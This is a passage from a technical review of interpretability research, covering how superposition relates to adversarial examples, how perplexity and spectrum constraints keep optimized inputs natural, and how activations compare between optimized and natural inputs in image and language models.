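| $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0.57 | 1.57 | 1.51 | class 2 (right) |
| $(0.71, -0.71)$ | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.09 | class 1 (wrong) |

With the second arrangement, the network predicts class 1, although the input contains no evidence for it. The evidence for class 3 cancels most of the evidence for class 2, and what remains looks like evidence for class 1.

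Stevinson and colleagues derived the most efficient attack from class $s$ to class $t$. It changes each input in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction with $w_t - w_s$, the difference between the directions the network uses to score the two classes. They then ran a standard gradient attack that did not use this formula, and its changes closely matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random changes.

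Other checks supported the same conclusion. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When training forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between other classes did not affect its inputs. The share of attacks that carried over between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the training data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement.

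This is good evidence that interference alone can produce adversarial examples, though Stevinson and colleagues note that they can also arise without it. Because overlap is almost the only weakness an attack could exploit in such a simple network, the experiment can't show how much overlap matters in networks with other weaknesses.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class outputs. They measured how much an attack pushed the image towards each class and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the attack's target class, which would match automatically. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, so the overlaps predicted an attack's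 side effects well when the overlaps were large.

The networks with little overlap were barely harder to fool, though. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised accuracy on normal images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The results also show that overlap in the last layer shapes an attack but isn't why it succeeds. When that overlap is reduced, attacks still work by other means, which might be overlap in earlier layers or the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

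### Training networks to resist attacks

If interference causes the vulnerability, training a network on attacked inputs should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found this in their small models. Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so for ResNet18, an image classifier, they used SAEs instead. SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of the ordinary model, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active SAE latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an SAE might also spread any unfamiliar activation over many latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Gorton and Lewis did not test for possible confounds in the reconstruction measure.

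Non-robust features, patterns that are useful but brittle, could also explain why robust networks have less superposition, because a network that stops using them has fewer features to store. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a small model to connect the two accounts. The model has 100 features, of which 30 are strong and 70, representing non-robust features, are thirty times weaker. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

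This result is hard to avoid with the settings given, because a typical attack is several times larger than a weak feature at its maximum, and the model can't reconstruct the weak features reliably however it arranges them. The experiment shows that dropping brittle features reduces superposition, but not whether the features that adversarial training removes from real networks were brittle because of the data or because of interference.

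Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They train an SAE on a layer, work out each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and calculate

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

$F$ is 5 if five latents share the activation equally, and close to 1 if one latent has nearly all of it. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In small models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true value. In image classifiers, adversarial training raised $F$ when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network was small. Adversarial training made the networks more robust even when it raised $F$.

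This rules out the simple claim that having fewer features per neuron makes a network robust. It is weaker evidence against the claim that interference matters, because $F$ counts features and doesn't measure how they overlap. Two features that point in opposite directions share a dimension, but a ReLU can remove the negative interference between them. The dip in vulnerability that Gorton and Lewis found occurred at this arrangement, and some of their robust models were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

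### A language model

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied OpenAI language model. Both started from the same weights and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. One trained normally, and the other also trained to predict the text while an attack shifted each token's embedding by up to a tenth of the average embedding's length. The attack raised the normal model's loss by 1.64 and the attack-trained model's by 0.36. Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time on prompts such as "After Ann and Tom ate, Tom gave the bill to".

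On that test, 1,612 SAE latents were active at the relevant words in the normal model and 1,196 in the robust one. Elimadi then extracted a circuit from each model and measured how much of the model's performance it restored. Restoring 85% took about 1,000 of the network's 32,491 connections in both models. Restoring 95% took up to 16,000 connections in the normal model, about half the total, but only 2,000 in the robust one. With a different training text, the figures for 95% were 8,000 and 2,000, respectively.

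So even on natural inputs, the normal model gets the last part of its performance from thousands of weak connections, and adversarial training removes the need for most of them. Those connections are a plausible place for shortcuts, but Elimadi didn't trace attacked inputs through the circuits, so the experiment doesn't show that attacks use them.

It doesn't measure interference directly either. The variation in the robust models' activations was concentrated in fewer dimensions, which by itself could make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not think of an explanation for better reconstruction other than less superposition, but this may be one. In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks followed the overlaps more closely when the activations were concentrated in fewer dimensions.

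### From small models to large ones

Large networks have overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, Meta's open language model, scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles. Larger models have more dimensions, but they also seem to store more features, since SAEs need bigger dictionaries to describe them. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold at larger scales and leave testing this to future work.

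The small models are easier to attack than real networks in one respect, because each feature has its own inputs and an attacker can raise any combination of features. In a real network, an attacker can only change pixels or tokens, which affect many features at once through many layers. Gorton and Lewis argue that the layers help the attacker, who can exploit interference at each one and let the errors build up. But the layers could also clean up interference before it accumulates, and Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question how much networks do this.

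The difference probably matters more for text than for images. A standard image for ResNet-50 has about 150,000 adjustable pixel values, enough to change many features slightly. A search over twelve-token prompts, like those of Thompson and colleagues, can change only twelve tokens, and there may be no such prompt that activates twenty features with the right overlaps.

Adversarial attacks and activation maximization also have different aims. An adversarial attack succeeds only if the correct answer stays the same, so it cannot add a real instance of the target. Activation maximization has no such constraint, so an input optimized for a dog-fur unit can contain fur. The size-limited search over 10,000 features also raises the true feature more than any other. Experiments on adversarial examples therefore probably overstate how much of a typical feature visualization consists of shortcuts.

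## Measuring how unnatural an input is, and constraining the search

The shortcuts that interference could create depend on combinations of features that seldom occur together. This may be a reason to suspect unnatural-looking inputs, and to try to prevent shortcuts by keeping the search close to ordinary text or photographs. Both require a measure of how unnatural an input is.

### Perplexity

For text, the usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads one token at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in place $i$, then for a text of $n$ tokens

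$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{cross-entropy}}$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, their negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 2.30 and give a perplexity of 10. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token instead has a probability of 0.000001, its negative logarithm is 13.82, and the average rises to 5.91 and the perplexity to about 368.

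Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of twelve-token stretches of the Pile. The average was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so typical text has a perplexity of about 40 and text one standard deviation above it has a perplexity of 121. They count a prompt of that length as within the normal range if its cross-entropy is below 6. Longer texts usually score lower, because the model has more context to predict from.

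Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so a low score doesn't rule out a single strange token that produces the input's entire effect. If eleven tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and the twelfth has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only 26, below that of typical real text.

### The frequency spectrum of an image

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). The Fourier transform gives each wave's magnitude (its strength) and phase (where its crests fall). Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies.

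*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) examined ten visualizations of a vision transformer for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They were made with the method of Olah and colleagues, which already boosts low frequencies. When Fel and colleagues averaged the Fourier magnitudes, the visualizations still had much more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet's training photographs. Visualizations of older networks such as VGG did not have this excess, and Fel and colleagues suspect that boosting low frequencies stops working once a network is deep enough.

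Comparing an image's Fourier magnitudes with the average for photographs ignores phase, which is mostly what people use to recognize objects. An image with those average magnitudes and random phases gets a perfect score, even though it is a cloudy texture with no object in it. A bad match therefore shows that an image is unnatural, but a good match is little evidence that it is natural.

### Penalizing unnatural text

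The same measures can steer a search while it runs. EPO, the algorithm that keeps eight prompts at once, scores a prompt $t$ by

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

where $f(t)$ is the target activation, $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's prediction from the tokens so far, and $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token. The second term is just $\lambda$ times the prompt's cross-entropy.

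Two prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for their "example" neuron show how $\lambda$ works. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" has an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. The score, activation minus $\lambda$ times cross-entropy, is higher for the garbled prompt when $\lambda = 0.5$ (6.29 versus 5.60) and higher for the fluent one when $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 versus 2.45).

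The best value of $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so EPO spreads its eight values from 0.1 to 10. The output is a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier: the prompts that no other prompt beats on both fluency and activation. The curves of three neurons in Pythia-12B differ a good deal:

| Neuron | Most fluent prompt | Strongest prompt with perplexity below 100 | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
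| Layer 2, neuron 0 | activation −0.05, perplexity 42 | activation 2.59, perplexity 82 | activation 6.71, perplexity 156,520 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | activation 4.61, perplexity 57 | activation 4.95, perplexity 85 | activation 6.78, perplexity 14,559 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | activation 0.13, perplexity 30 | activation 3.03, perplexity 94 | activation 3.62, perplexity 7,854 |

Fairly normal text reaches 84% of the highest activation found for the layer 17 neuron, but only 39% for the layer 2 neuron. Gibberish may activate the layer 2 neuron more strongly just because it contains more of the tokens that normally activate it, so the gap doesn't show that gibberish works by a shortcut. The curves also come from one run per neuron. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on the "example" neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among inputs with a cross-entropy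 below 5 varied from 0 to 8.6.

EPO changes one token at a time, which makes some improvements hard to reach. If a useful word consists of two tokens, swapping in only one of them makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation at all. Graham and colleagues built two variants that make larger jumps:

- EPO-Assist sends the current prompts to GPT-4o, a general language model, every 50 rounds. GPT-4o looks for patterns in them and writes more natural versions, which join the population for further search.
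- EPO-Inpainting stops every 15 rounds and freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites everything else.

ContextBench compares methods only on outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 (a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100). On latents from Gemma 2 2B, EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, and plain EPO beat the strongest natural examples on about 95%. Only 124 of the 306 outputs from GCG, which has no fluency term, fell in this range.

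Graham and colleagues chose the range to match human-written text, but its upper end is permissive. The "Longlowball" prompt, at 7.68, would pass easily, although the two scales aren't exactly comparable because they score with different models and use longer texts. Staying inside the range rules out the worst gibberish but doesn't show that an output is natural.

To check that cross-entropy tracks fluency, they asked five people to rate 80 sentences from 0 to 5, twenty from each of four methods. The rank correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94. This strongly supports using cross-entropy to order the methods. But the sample mixes GPT-4o's polished sentences with EPO's rougher ones, and a large gap between methods can produce a high correlation even if cross-entropy orders sentences within each method poorly. A rank correlation also doesn't show where the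 cut-off should be.

### Keeping images natural

Fel and colleagues turned their spectrum comparison into a constraint. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), writes the image's Fourier transform as $re^{i\varphi}$, sets every magnitude $r$ to its average over natural images, and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\big)$$

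Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $\mathcal{L}$ is the activation to maximize. The search also crops the image at random and adds noise at every step, so the image must still produce a high activation after small changes. For the vision transformer, the average distance between a visualization and photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers, was 1,097, compared with 1,817 for the earlier method.

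The constraints that keep the images closer to photographs also lower their activation. In tests on a related transformer, removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant regions increased the images' distance from the photographs from 572 to 707, on the same kind of measure, and raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7.

Researchers still use MACO, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes it as ensuring that images stay within the natural distribution. This overstates what MACO does, since the cloudy texture with random phases also satisfies its constraint. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that MACO still produces repetitive patterns on modern networks.

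VITAL instead measures naturalness inside the network. It takes a set of reference photographs, such as those that activate a unit most, and records the activations they cause in earlier layers. The search then builds an image whose activations have the same distribution. To compare the two distributions, it sorts both lists of values and penalizes the difference between the largest values, the second largest, and so on. For units in the middle of the network, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, because grass may activate many channels in bird photographs without contributing to a beak detector.

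VITAL comes closer to constraining the upstream route than any pixel-based method does. It still compares each channel separately, so an image could match the references on every channel yet combine the channels in a way that no photograph does, which is how a shortcut through interference would work. Because the references define the target, VITAL is also poorly suited to finding a mechanism that none of them uses.

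A simpler way to stay near natural images is to start from one. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a search that begins with a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever activates the target:

$$\max_x\; f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\| h_\ell(\tau(x)) - h_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\|$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and $h_\ell$ gives the activations at an early layer $\ell$. The penalty keeps the network's early activations on the new image close to those on the photograph.

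Penalizing changes to the pixels allows faint patterns to spread over the whole image. For example, an image with stripes that alternate between brightness 0.50 and 0.52 is close to a plain grey image of either brightness. Its pixel distance to each plain image is about 70% of the distance between the two plain images. But a person would see the striped image as the odd one out, and so would it be in the early layers of a network, because those layers detect edges.

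The researchers tested whether the network processes the accentuated images normally. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, altered each to exaggerate its own class, and compared the resulting activations with those of other photographs of that class. With a moderate penalty $\lambda$, the accentuated images correlated with the photographs at least as well as the photographs did with each other. Ordinary visualizations did not. Without the penalty, the accentuated images drifted towards ordinary visualizations, and too strong a penalty worsened the match in later layers.

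This is an easy case, because each image starts as a typical photograph of its class and keeps most of its content. Similar activations also don't prove that the same components produce the class score. But the experiment shows that a search can raise an activation while staying in the region where natural images of the class lie.

Optimizing a photograph can add a feature that the photograph didn't contain. When the researchers accentuated a photograph of an iguana for "school bus", one of the classes the photograph suppressed most, the iguana came to look substantially more like a bus. A viewer might think the network had detected something bus-like in the original photograph. To prevent this, the researchers recommend hiding the changes wherever the original photograph doesn't activate the feature.

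### Natural inputs and natural mechanisms

An input's naturalness and the mechanism the network uses to process it do not determine each other. The "Longlowball" prompt is nonsense, but it ends in "so for example", and another garbled prompt ends in "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 in this neuron almost always come from phrases of this kind, so the simplest explanation is that the neuron fires for its usual reason and the surrounding nonsense adds a little to the activation.

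Cardoso and colleagues have broader evidence that gibberish prompts often contain the same pattern as natural examples. Three raters compared prompts for 60 latents with the latents' strongest natural examples and scored, from 1 to 5, how clearly each prompt showed the same pattern. GCG's prompts had no fluency constraint, yet those that activated their latent more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.645), and the large majority of those that activated it more than any natural example were interpretable. The raters judged only the wording, though, so a prompt could contain the right word while something else activates the latent.

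A high activation is no better as a guide. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a search for images that activate the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, in a model that predicts human brain activity. The optimized image activated the modelled area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense, only that the search found a pattern that suits the area's tuning better than photographs can.

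The story task in ContextBench, which included the politician's healthcare plan, shows the opposite problem, where a change reads well but doesn't work the way the tester intended. Sometimes EPO rewrites the middle sentence as a human editor would. To make an injured hiker more likely than a triumphant one, it produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." In another story, the middle sentence describes new locks and an alarm system, and the final word should change from "secure" to "vulnerable". EPO just added "however" to the end of the sentence, which makes the model predict a contrast even though the house is as well protected as before.

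The sentence about shingles in the healthcare story is harder to classify. It doesn't work the way a careless politician would, but it may well engage the same mechanism as an ordinary text about skin complaints, because the model learned the link between shingles and a rash from natural text. Whether an optimized input shares a mechanism with natural inputs therefore depends on which natural inputs we compare it to.

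Graham and colleagues counted such tricks in a random sample of 20 stories. The most common was inserting the target word itself, which EPO and GCG each did in 8 stories and EPO-Assist did in 2. In this small sample, EPO's fluency penalty did not reduce this crudest shortcut, while GPT-4o's rewriting removed most cases. EPO also used a word's second meaning once and a conjunction once.

The four possible combinations all have examples:

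| Input | Mechanism | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Shared with natural inputs | Accentuated photographs; the hiker's unsuitable gear | Correlated activations for the photographs; only the wording for the hiker |
| Natural | Different | "however" after the locks and alarm | Only the wording |
| Unnatural | Shared with natural inputs | Gibberish ending in "so for example" | The wording, and human ratings of similar prompts |
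| Unnatural | Different | The shingles sentence, compared with the careless politician | The wording for text; for images, networks that researchers altered to work this way |

The second row covers more than conjunctions. Thompson and colleagues' adversarial prompts include the one with "example f.ie." and another ending in "(ie example, if". The latter has a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost exactly the average for real text, so a fluency filter would have kept it.

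The table can't show how common each combination is. Unnatural inputs probably use shortcuts more often, since a freer search can reach more of them, but these experiments don't measure the difference. The table's evidence for text comes from reading the prompts, which is a weak way to identify a mechanism.

### What a constraint costs

The most obvious drawback of a fluency penalty is a weaker search. Cardoso and colleagues added one to GCG on 50 latents, most of them hard to activate, and tried four values of $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 9. Higher values lowered the activations across the whole set, although the team had thought the penalty might help by steering the search away from dead ends in gibberish. A penalty of 1 also did not make the prompts noticeably more interpretable to the raters.

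Strict fluency constraints can also remove optimization's advantage over searching a dataset. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and looked for text that aligned the activations with them. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. EPO kept its advantage at equal fluency for the "example" neuron, so the effect of the constraint depends on the target, but a random direction is perhaps more representative of a feature that nobody understands yet.

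Badly written text can also have low perplexity. Suppose a prompt repeats one word twelve times. If the model gives the first two tokens a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.9, the perplexity is about 3.5, far lower than for a normal sentence of that length. ContextBench therefore sets a lower limit of 3 as well as an upper limit. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on the model that calculates it. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models produce prompts that people understand better.

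The penalty causes the most serious problems for rare mechanisms. Suppose a feature activates only on three particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in a million. In a twelve-token prompt with $\lambda = 1$, each of these tokens lowers the score by 13.8/12, or about 1.15, compared with 0.31 for a typical token. Replacing a typical token with the first correct one therefore lowers the score by about 0.84, and the search rejects the change because the feature doesn't activate until all three tokens are present. Without the penalty, the same change would have left the score unchanged.

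Some real prompts exceed the limits too. The garbled prompt with "ejemplo" has a cross-entropy of 9.66, so a cut-off of 9 would have discarded it, along with the evidence that the neuron responds to Spanish. Fel and colleagues likewise argue that a visualization may have to leave the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature an image network relies on.

With images, a constraint can remove a mechanism that natural inputs use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that networks can classify new photographs well using high-frequency patterns that people can't recognize. Ilyas and colleagues found similar invisible patterns that predict the labels of real photographs. A search that suppresses high frequencies gives a clearer picture, but it may leave out part of what the unit detects. *Feature Accentuation* reports a milder problem. Fixing the magnitudes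 as MACO does, but to those of the starting photograph, gave noisier images with less contrast, and the researchers chose a looser constraint.

Some methods limit how much a fluency penalty hinders the search. In ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' algorithm, the penalty starts near zero and grows, so early rounds can explore gibberish and later rounds can make it more fluent. A user can also set a threshold below which the penalty disappears, so the search isn't rewarded for making text more predictable than necessary. EPO's trade-off curve also helps because it keeps strange prompts alongside fluent ones for comparison. The strange prompts probably work the way natural text does if both kinds contain a phrase such as "for example", but if they have nothing in common, the activations are worth examining.

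## Comparing activations inside the network

The wording of a prompt or the appearance of an image is weak evidence of how a neural network processes it. Activations are more direct evidence. Researchers can run the same network on optimized and natural inputs, record the activations at each layer and measure how similar they are.

### Photographs and visualizations in Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues first used their fooling circuit to show that photographs and optimized images could activate a unit through different components. They then compared the activations that the two kinds of images produce in an unaltered Inception-V1. For the optimized images, they used visualizations of units in the last layer, because each of those units corresponds to a known class. If the visualization of the cat unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the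 same earlier units as photographs of cats.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the activations for each input from lowest to highest and compares the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For each layer, they averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

- $s_{\text{same}}$: two photographs of the same class;
- $s_{\text{diff}}$: two photographs of different classes;
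- $s_{\text{vis}}$: a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

They then put the last average on a scale set by the other two:

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose the activations for two cat photographs correlate at 0.6, those for a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.2, and those for a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.24. Then $S = (0.24 - 0.2)/(0.6 - 0.2) = 0.1$, so by this measure the visualization is only a tenth of the way from an unrelated photograph to another cat photograph.

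Comparing all the test photographs at all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each and compared a sample of the pairs. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified.

$S$ was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that the activations for a cat visualization were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for flowers or pizzas are. $S$ rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level details, but they expect it to match in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process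 natural images.

The rise in similarity near the output is poor evidence of a shared route. The search pushes up the same class score that the photographs produce, so some similarity in the last layers is likely whatever route the signal took. Geirhos and colleagues also warn against treating this rise as a sign of a shared route, and they call passing their test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization method. Whether failing the test shows a different route depends on what else can lower the test score.

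### Activity that plays no part in the result

Geirhos and colleagues define a path as a set of connected units that runs from the input to the unit under study. If each path is written as a list with a 1 for every unit on it and a 0 for every other unit, the correlation between two lists measures how much the paths overlap. Geirhos and colleagues then replace the ones and zeros with the units' activations. This is the weak step, because a unit can be active without contributing to the unit under study.

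Görgün and colleagues show a case of this in ResNet-50. They studied an ear-detecting neuron and two earlier channels that were highly active on the same picture, one on the ears and the other on the background. Using layer-wise relevance propagation, which estimates how much each earlier activation contributed to the neuron's activation, they found that only the ear channel mattered.

Photographs of one class often share a background, which makes their activations more similar but doesn't show how the network activates the class unit. A visualization may lack that background, and it may fill the frame with patterns that activate many channels with no effect on the class unit. Either difference lowers $S$, even if the visualization activates the class unit through the same mechanism as the photographs.

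The effect could be large. Imagine a layer with 1,000 channels, of which the target unit reads only ten, chosen at random:

| Compared with a photograph, the optimized input | Rank correlation | Same signal to the target unit? |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the ten channels and scrambles the other 990 | about 0.01 | Yes |
| scrambles the ten channels and keeps the other 990 | about 0.99 | No |

Real units usually depend on many more channels, so the mismatch should be smaller. But the correlation gives every channel equal weight, regardless of how the target unit uses it.

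The correlation also depends on where features appear in the image, because it compares activations position by position. Inception-V1's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions. An ear in the top left corner doesn't match an ear in the bottom right, although the same filter detects both. This lowers the similarity between photographs as well, but photographs usually have the object near the middle, whereas visualizations often repeat parts of it all over the picture.

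These effects probably don't explain the whole result. If the visualizations engaged the usual detectors for paws and whiskers, the middle layers should respond to them at least a little more as they do to cats than to pizzas. The near-zero scores there are a good reason to suspect a different route, but they don't measure how much of the route differs. Low scores in the earliest layers are weaker evidence, because photographs of the same class are hardly more alike there than photographs of different classes. When that gap in similarity is only 0.02, a change of 0.002 in $s_{\text{vis}}$ moves $S$ by 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01.

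Scores above 1 are also hard to interpret. *Feature Accentuation* reports that its altered photographs scored above 1, and describes them as "supernatural images" that follow the typical circuit for a class more closely than real photographs do. A simpler explanation is that their activations contain less of the variation peculiar to individual photographs. Suppose each photograph's activations consist of a pattern common to the class plus variation peculiar to that photograph, and two photographs correlate at 0.6. An image that produced only the common pattern would correlate with each photograph at $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$. With $s_{\text{diff}} = 0.2$, its score would be about 1.4.

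Because the method penalizes changes to early activations, it also partly optimizes for the quantity that the test measures. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for such a method than for one that ignores internal activations.

### Human-written and machine-generated prompts

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared activations in two open language models from Meta, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, which are small by current standards. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. Each kind of fact had prompts of three types:

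- human prompts, such as "belongs to the continent of", placed after the name of the place;
- discrete machine prompts, which are five tokens that a gradient-guided search called AutoPrompt picks from the vocabulary (one of them reads "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough");
- continuous machine prompts, which are five vectors that a method called OptiPrompt adjusts directly and that need not correspond to any token.

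Both searches maximize correct answers over a set of training examples, not the activation of one unit, so the experiment concerns inputs that lead to the same output. Kervadec and colleagues discarded prompts with an accuracy of 10% or less. For OPT-1.3b, 24 kinds of fact remained:

| OPT-1.3b | Human | Discrete machine | Continuous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
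| Perplexity | about 400 | about 30,300 | not calculated |
| Entropy of the output (lower means more confident) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Share of attention values that add up to 90% of the attention | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

The machine prompts worked better than the human ones, even though the discrete machine prompts had about 75 times the perplexity. In OPT-350m, attention was more concentrated with machine prompts: a fixed share of the attention was covered by 34.4% of the values for human prompts and 23.2% for continuous machine prompts. Kervadec and colleagues count this as a clear difference between the types, but it almost disappears in the larger model, and prompts of the same type vary far more than the gap between types.

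Their main evidence comes from the units in the MLP blocks. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its activation was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects, such as the places in the continent task. The overlap of two prompts is the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. Prompts of the same type for the same task overlapped by 33% to 66%, and prompts of different types by 13% to 26%.

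These percentages can make the overlap seem smaller than it is. If two prompts each activate 1,000 units and have 400 in common, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 25%, even though each prompt shares 40% of its units with the other. Extra activity also lowers the percentage. If one prompt activates 1,000 units and another activates the same 1,000 plus 3,000 more, the overlap is again 25%, although the second prompt activates every unit that the first one does.

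Kervadec and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier at each layer to tell the prompt types apart from these activations. The classifiers did much better than chance at every layer of both models, even on kinds of fact absent from their training data, and each needed only about 0.5% of its layer's units. These units might respond to garbled text, in which case they would be active whether or not they help to produce the answer.

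Kervadec and colleagues do consider the effect on the output. They picked out units that one prompt type activates often and the others rarely, and kept those where a small change would most affect the model's top answer. In Wikipedia text, the units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, and those typical of continuous prompts to punctuation, symbols and scraps of code. They therefore suggested that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. For discrete prompts, the evidence comes from only four units in each model, and in the larger model those units also responded to many ordinary words.

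The machine prompts depended on something the models had learned. When Kervadec and colleagues ran the same searches on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, the discrete prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly every case. If these prompts work through an unusual mechanism, that mechanism is a by-product of training on natural text.

The most puzzling result is that the overlap in units barely predicts whether a human prompt and a discrete machine prompt give the same answer. The correlation between overlap and agreement for these pairs was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger, compared with 0.66 and 0.60 for pairs of human prompts. If the shared units carried the answer, prompts that shared more of them should agree more often. The two types of prompt may reach the same answer by separate routes, or the measure may be dominated by units that have no effect on the answer. Part of the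 drop may also be statistical, because the overlaps between types are all low and a narrow range of values tends to weaken a correlation. Removing parts of the prompt and seeing what changes is a better way to decide, and the same group did this in a later study, which belongs with the causal tests.

### How alike should two inputs be?

Neither study can interpret its raw numbers without a baseline, and they chose different ones:

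| | Geirhos and colleagues | Kervadec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Rank correlation over all activations in a layer | Share of active MLP units in common |
| Level expected for similar inputs | Photographs of one class | Prompts of one type for the same task |
| Level expected for unrelated inputs | Photographs of different classes | None |
| Comparison among optimized inputs | No | Yes |

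The language-model study by Kervadec and colleagues lacks a baseline for unrelated inputs. Two prompts that each activate a random third of the units would overlap by 20%, which is within the range the study found between prompt types. Without the overlap between human prompts for different tasks, we can't tell whether machine prompts resemble human ones any more than unrelated human prompts resemble each other. Suppose two human prompts for the same task overlap by 60%, and a human and a machine prompt by 20%. On the scale Geirhos and colleagues use, the machine prompt would score 0.2 if unrelated human prompts overlap by 10%, and 0 if they overlap by 20%.

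The upper baseline favors the human prompts because they are paraphrases of one another and often share words. Human prompts with more similar wording had more similar activations (correlations of 0.73 and 0.65 in the two models). If two natural texts led to the same answer in very different words, their activations might overlap much less. Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for a single task share few individual neurons also suggests this.

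Discrete machine prompts overlapped more with each other than with human prompts, although each came from a separate search. This suggests that the searches keep finding similar solutions. The image study didn't compare optimized inputs with each other, and it would be useful to know whether visualizations of one class also resemble each other in the layers where they don't resemble photographs.

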